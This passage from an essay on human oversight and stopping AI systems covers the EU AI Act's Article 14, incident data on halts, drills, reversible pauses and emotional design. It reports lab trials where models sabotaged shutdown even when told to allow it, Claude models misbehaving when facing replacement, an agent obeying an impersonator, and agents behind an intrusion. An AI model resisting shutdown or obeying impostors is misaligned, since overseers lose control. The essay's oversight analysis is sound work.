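An outside authority also needs a clear standard of evidence. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and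 already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

Both sides may have had reasonable arguments, but they hadn't agreed on a test to settle the dispute, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or a false alarm.

A decision-maker with no stake in a system may also stop it too readily, because other people bear the consequences. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court criticised the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

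Under California's rules for oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An AI company could adapt this by letting any tester demand a review and giving the final decision to someone outside the product team. That would use the knowledge of people close to the system without leaving the decision to those who want to launch it.

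### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act includes some of these ideas. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, such as AI in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, including amendments from the Digital Omnibus package.

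The law firm activeMind.legal reproduces the article's list of what overseers must be able to do. In plain terms, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

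The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is probably the weakest, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The list also leaves out fear and pity. An overseer could have the required button and still be afraid of how her manager would react if she pressed it.

Perez points out that the Act doesn't settle who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. Organisations using a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority has the power to use the built-in stop. Authorities can restrict a system or recall it from the market, but this is slower. Technical standards may fill in some details, but the relevant European standard on oversight was still in development when Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), revised its guidance in December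 2025.

Article 14 also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It probably wouldn't have applied to Summer Yue's email assistant.

### Who may order a halt

Perez argues that a "kill switch" is only one part of stopping an AI system, and that the law must also establish who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what records to keep or when to resume.

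Perez's evidence includes 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database. Two language models from rival companies classified each case, and he resolved the hardest disagreements. In 972 cases (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped only 32 of the other 241. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest.

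In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. Fear, pity, fatigue or self-interest might have mattered in these cases, though Perez didn't measure people's motives. The table shows what was missing in the other 632, where a stop was possible only in principle.

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
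| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Among AI agents and other highly autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Giving more people legal authority would therefore do little for these systems unless someone also built working controls.

The totals depend heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as lacking legal authority, although he also recorded that reliable screening for them wasn't technically feasible. The two models' answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60% of cases. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it will contain few cases in which someone quietly stopped a system before it did any harm.

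Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each point where someone could halt an agent, and an emergency public power over the infrastructure agents run on. He also wants backup measures in case the stop fails, and access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence they need. The emergency power is the most contentious proposal, because cutting off a cloud service could affect many harmless users. Perez accepts that the law must guard against stopping too much as well as too little.

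### A stop that doesn't depend on a message

Yue's agent kept deleting email after she told it to stop, but it couldn't continue once she had shut down its programs. Closing a program or cancelling a password removes a model's means of acting, even if the model ignores instructions.

In more than 100,000 laboratory trials with 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Perez reports that some did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's message. Stronger wording therefore can't substitute for a control outside the model.

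These situations were artificial and don't show how often resistance happens in ordinary use. A model can also be too obedient. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent what to do. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him administrative control. A good stop control should check who is using it, because an attacker could do damage by stopping a useful system.

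The control also has to reach every part of the system. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing the source, but OpenAI took about four more days to trace it to its own agents. Blocking an agent in one place may leave copies of it, or tasks it has already scheduled, running elsewhere.

Stopping a machine can make things worse if nobody has planned what happens next. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked train's locomotive and left its engine off, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the train had too few hand brakes set to hold it on the slope. It rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, killing 47 people. Likewise, an operator who cuts off an AI agent that manages hospital equipment needs a safe way to run the equipment without it.

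### Practising the stop

A drill could teach an overseer where the controls are and what it is like to use them. An operator might give an agent a copy of the company's files, have it start deleting them without warning the overseer, and time how long she takes to stop it. In some drills the agent could plead or make threats. Others should include odd but harmless behaviour, so that she doesn't learn to stop the agent whenever it does something unusual.

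Airline pilots followed the stall procedure less well when they weren't expecting a stall, so a drill that everyone knows about may make a team look better prepared than it is. But frequent surprise drills could act like false alarms and lead people to assume that a real emergency is another exercise.

Two accidents on the same station escalator in Somerville, next to Boston, suggest that simpler preparation may help. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. News of the first accident may have helped as much as the campaign, and two accidents are too few to separate the effects.

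Anthropic's test of whether people would refuse a dangerous command shows that companies can measure how well people oversee AI agents. The test didn't cover whether practice makes them better at it. To find out, researchers could run a trial in which half the overseers get drills, then compare how both groups respond to a fault they haven't seen before, including how often they stop an agent needlessly.

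In 2024, Crafa and Scantamburlo ran a gentler exercise with a company, a group of researchers and a group of students. Participants read about an AI application, privately wrote down its risks and chose the one they thought most important. They then took turns reading their notes aloud in a circle, without explanation or comment, while the others listened and took notes. This format could keep a confident colleague from talking others out of a concern, but it lets people practise judging risks rather than stopping a live system.

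### Pauses that can be undone

A pause is easier to justify if restarting is quick and nothing is lost. In the payroll example, cutting the cost of a needless stop from £20,000 to £5,000 would lower the intervention threshold from 2% to about 0.5%, so the overseer could act on much weaker evidence.

Making a restart depend on a repair can keep a temporary stop from ending too early. It gives people something to check before restarting, whereas a fixed date may arrive before anyone has repaired the fault. The 737 MAX grounding had no fixed end date, and each aircraft could return only after its operator had made the required corrections. Anthropic's withdrawn models also came back in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after the company had trained a filter to block the demonstrated way around its safeguards.

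Retiring a model can be reversible too. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also planned to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

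The promise to preserve a model's weights might make it easier for people to retire a model they feel sorry for. The iCat participants had read that they would be erasing the robot for good, and many people may find it easier to store a system than to destroy it. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling overseers that the weights will be preserved makes them act sooner.

Preserving a model's weights has drawbacks beyond the cost of storage. Someone could steal the weights, and a dangerous model remains available to whoever controls them. A regulator may also want a model deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' images without proper consent. Ending a pause also doesn't restore what people lost during it, such as a month of work or an important medical appointment.

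### Making systems less expressive

Designers could make AI systems less likely to provoke fear or pity, instead of helping people manage those feelings. An overseer would receive a plain report of what an agent had done and could still do, with no pleading, threats or claims about its inner life.

The best evidence that removing a system's pleas helps people switch it off is Horstmann's experiment, in which almost everyone switched the robot off if it didn't beg. Removing the pleas may also work better than telling overseers that the system has no feelings, since people sometimes spare a chatbot even if they doubt it can suffer.

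But making AI systems bland could backfire if it is done inconsistently. People hesitated longest when a machinelike robot suddenly begged, so an emotional message from a normally bland AI system might be especially unsettling. Blandness also doesn't help with faults that nobody notices. An agent can leak passwords while writing plain, tidy reports, and removing strange language from a faulty system could remove a clue that something is wrong.

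A company could save the system's full output as evidence for investigators and show the overseer a plain summary. The summary would have to come from activity logs, because the system's own account might be wrong. This looks promising, but it would need testing with people making real decisions.

### Feelings that fit what the system is

A bland design could also hide something that matters morally. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) argue that an AI system should evoke feelings that fit its capacities and its *moral status*, meaning whether and how much it matters for its own sake. A cat has moral status, but most people think a car doesn't.

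Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe two ways to get the strength of these feelings wrong. People *overshoot* when they respond to a simple tool as if it were a person, and *undershoot* when they treat a being that matters as if it were a tool. People can also have the wrong kind of feeling, as when someone mistakes an animal's distress for excitement. A company might even take an assistant that can suffer and design it to express delight at working 168 hours a week.

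Their clearest example of undershooting is an AI system that has the same interests as an adult human but is housed in a plain box with a text screen. It wants to live, but it can only display "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". A user might know that the box contains a person and still press Y for a trivial reason. If such a system existed, making it less expressive would help overseers make the wrong decision without hesitating.

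Nobody knows how to measure an AI system's moral status, and experts disagree about what it depends on, so Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designs should reflect this uncertainty. When someone asks a chatbot whether it has feelings, it could explain why experts disagree. Systems that are more likely to have moral status could have more features such as faces and voices. If a system probably has agency but probably can't feel, its design should suggest agency without suggesting feelings.

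Designing AI systems to evoke fitting feelings would be hard. The same chatbot attracts some people and repels others, so no single design will work for everyone. Schwitzgebel and Sebo note that some companies may also deliberately get it wrong, either increasing emotional appeal to exploit users' attachment or reducing it to avoid regulation or make AI easier to use as a tool. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment on whether designing for fitting feelings works.

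Their policy also leaves open what an overseer should do when a system both matters morally and is dangerous. Sympathy for the system could be appropriate and still delay a necessary stop. A reversible pause would help because it limits the danger without destroying the system.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo agree with the first approach in many cases. If a system is unlikely to have morally important interests, they would avoid designing it to evoke strong feelings, except in fiction and role-play. They also think a company may tone down a chatbot's humanlike features to correct for users' tendency to see it as more human than it is. They are less sure about making a system seem to matter less than it does for safety's sake, because this is arguably deceptive.

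### Treating unease as information

Both approaches try to control which feelings a system produces. A third is to record people's feelings and check what caused them, because a feeling can point to a fault that no test yet measures. The GPT-4o testers, for example, sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off before OpenAI had a test for flattery.

An overseer who feels uneasy could write down the time, the output that bothered her and what she fears might happen. Someone else would look for evidence, for example by checking the logs or repeating the task. Her record alone would not stop the system unless it met one of the written criteria. This separates noticing a problem from deciding what to do about it, much as California's refineries separate recommending a shutdown from ordering one.

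The main objection to recording and investigating unease is that it often depends on a system's tone instead of the danger it poses. A rude but harmless chatbot could fill the record with complaints, while a fault with no outward signs would produce none. In the Python experiment, people usually felt confident when they had missed a defect. Investigating every uncomfortable feeling would also take time away from other checks.

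An operator can test whether people's unease about a session is worth investigating by also checking some sessions at random. In a hypothetical example, investigators find a serious fault in 12 of 100 sessions that made someone uneasy and in 2 of 100 random ones. Unease would then be a useful signal, even though 88 of the uneasy sessions had no serious fault. If investigators found only 2 faulty sessions in each group, the operator would do better to spend the time on random checks. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for people overseeing AI.

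The investigators shouldn't know which sessions made someone uneasy, or they may search those more thoroughly. The operator should also keep the random checks even if unease proves useful, because they are the only part of this method that would catch a fault that bothered nobody.
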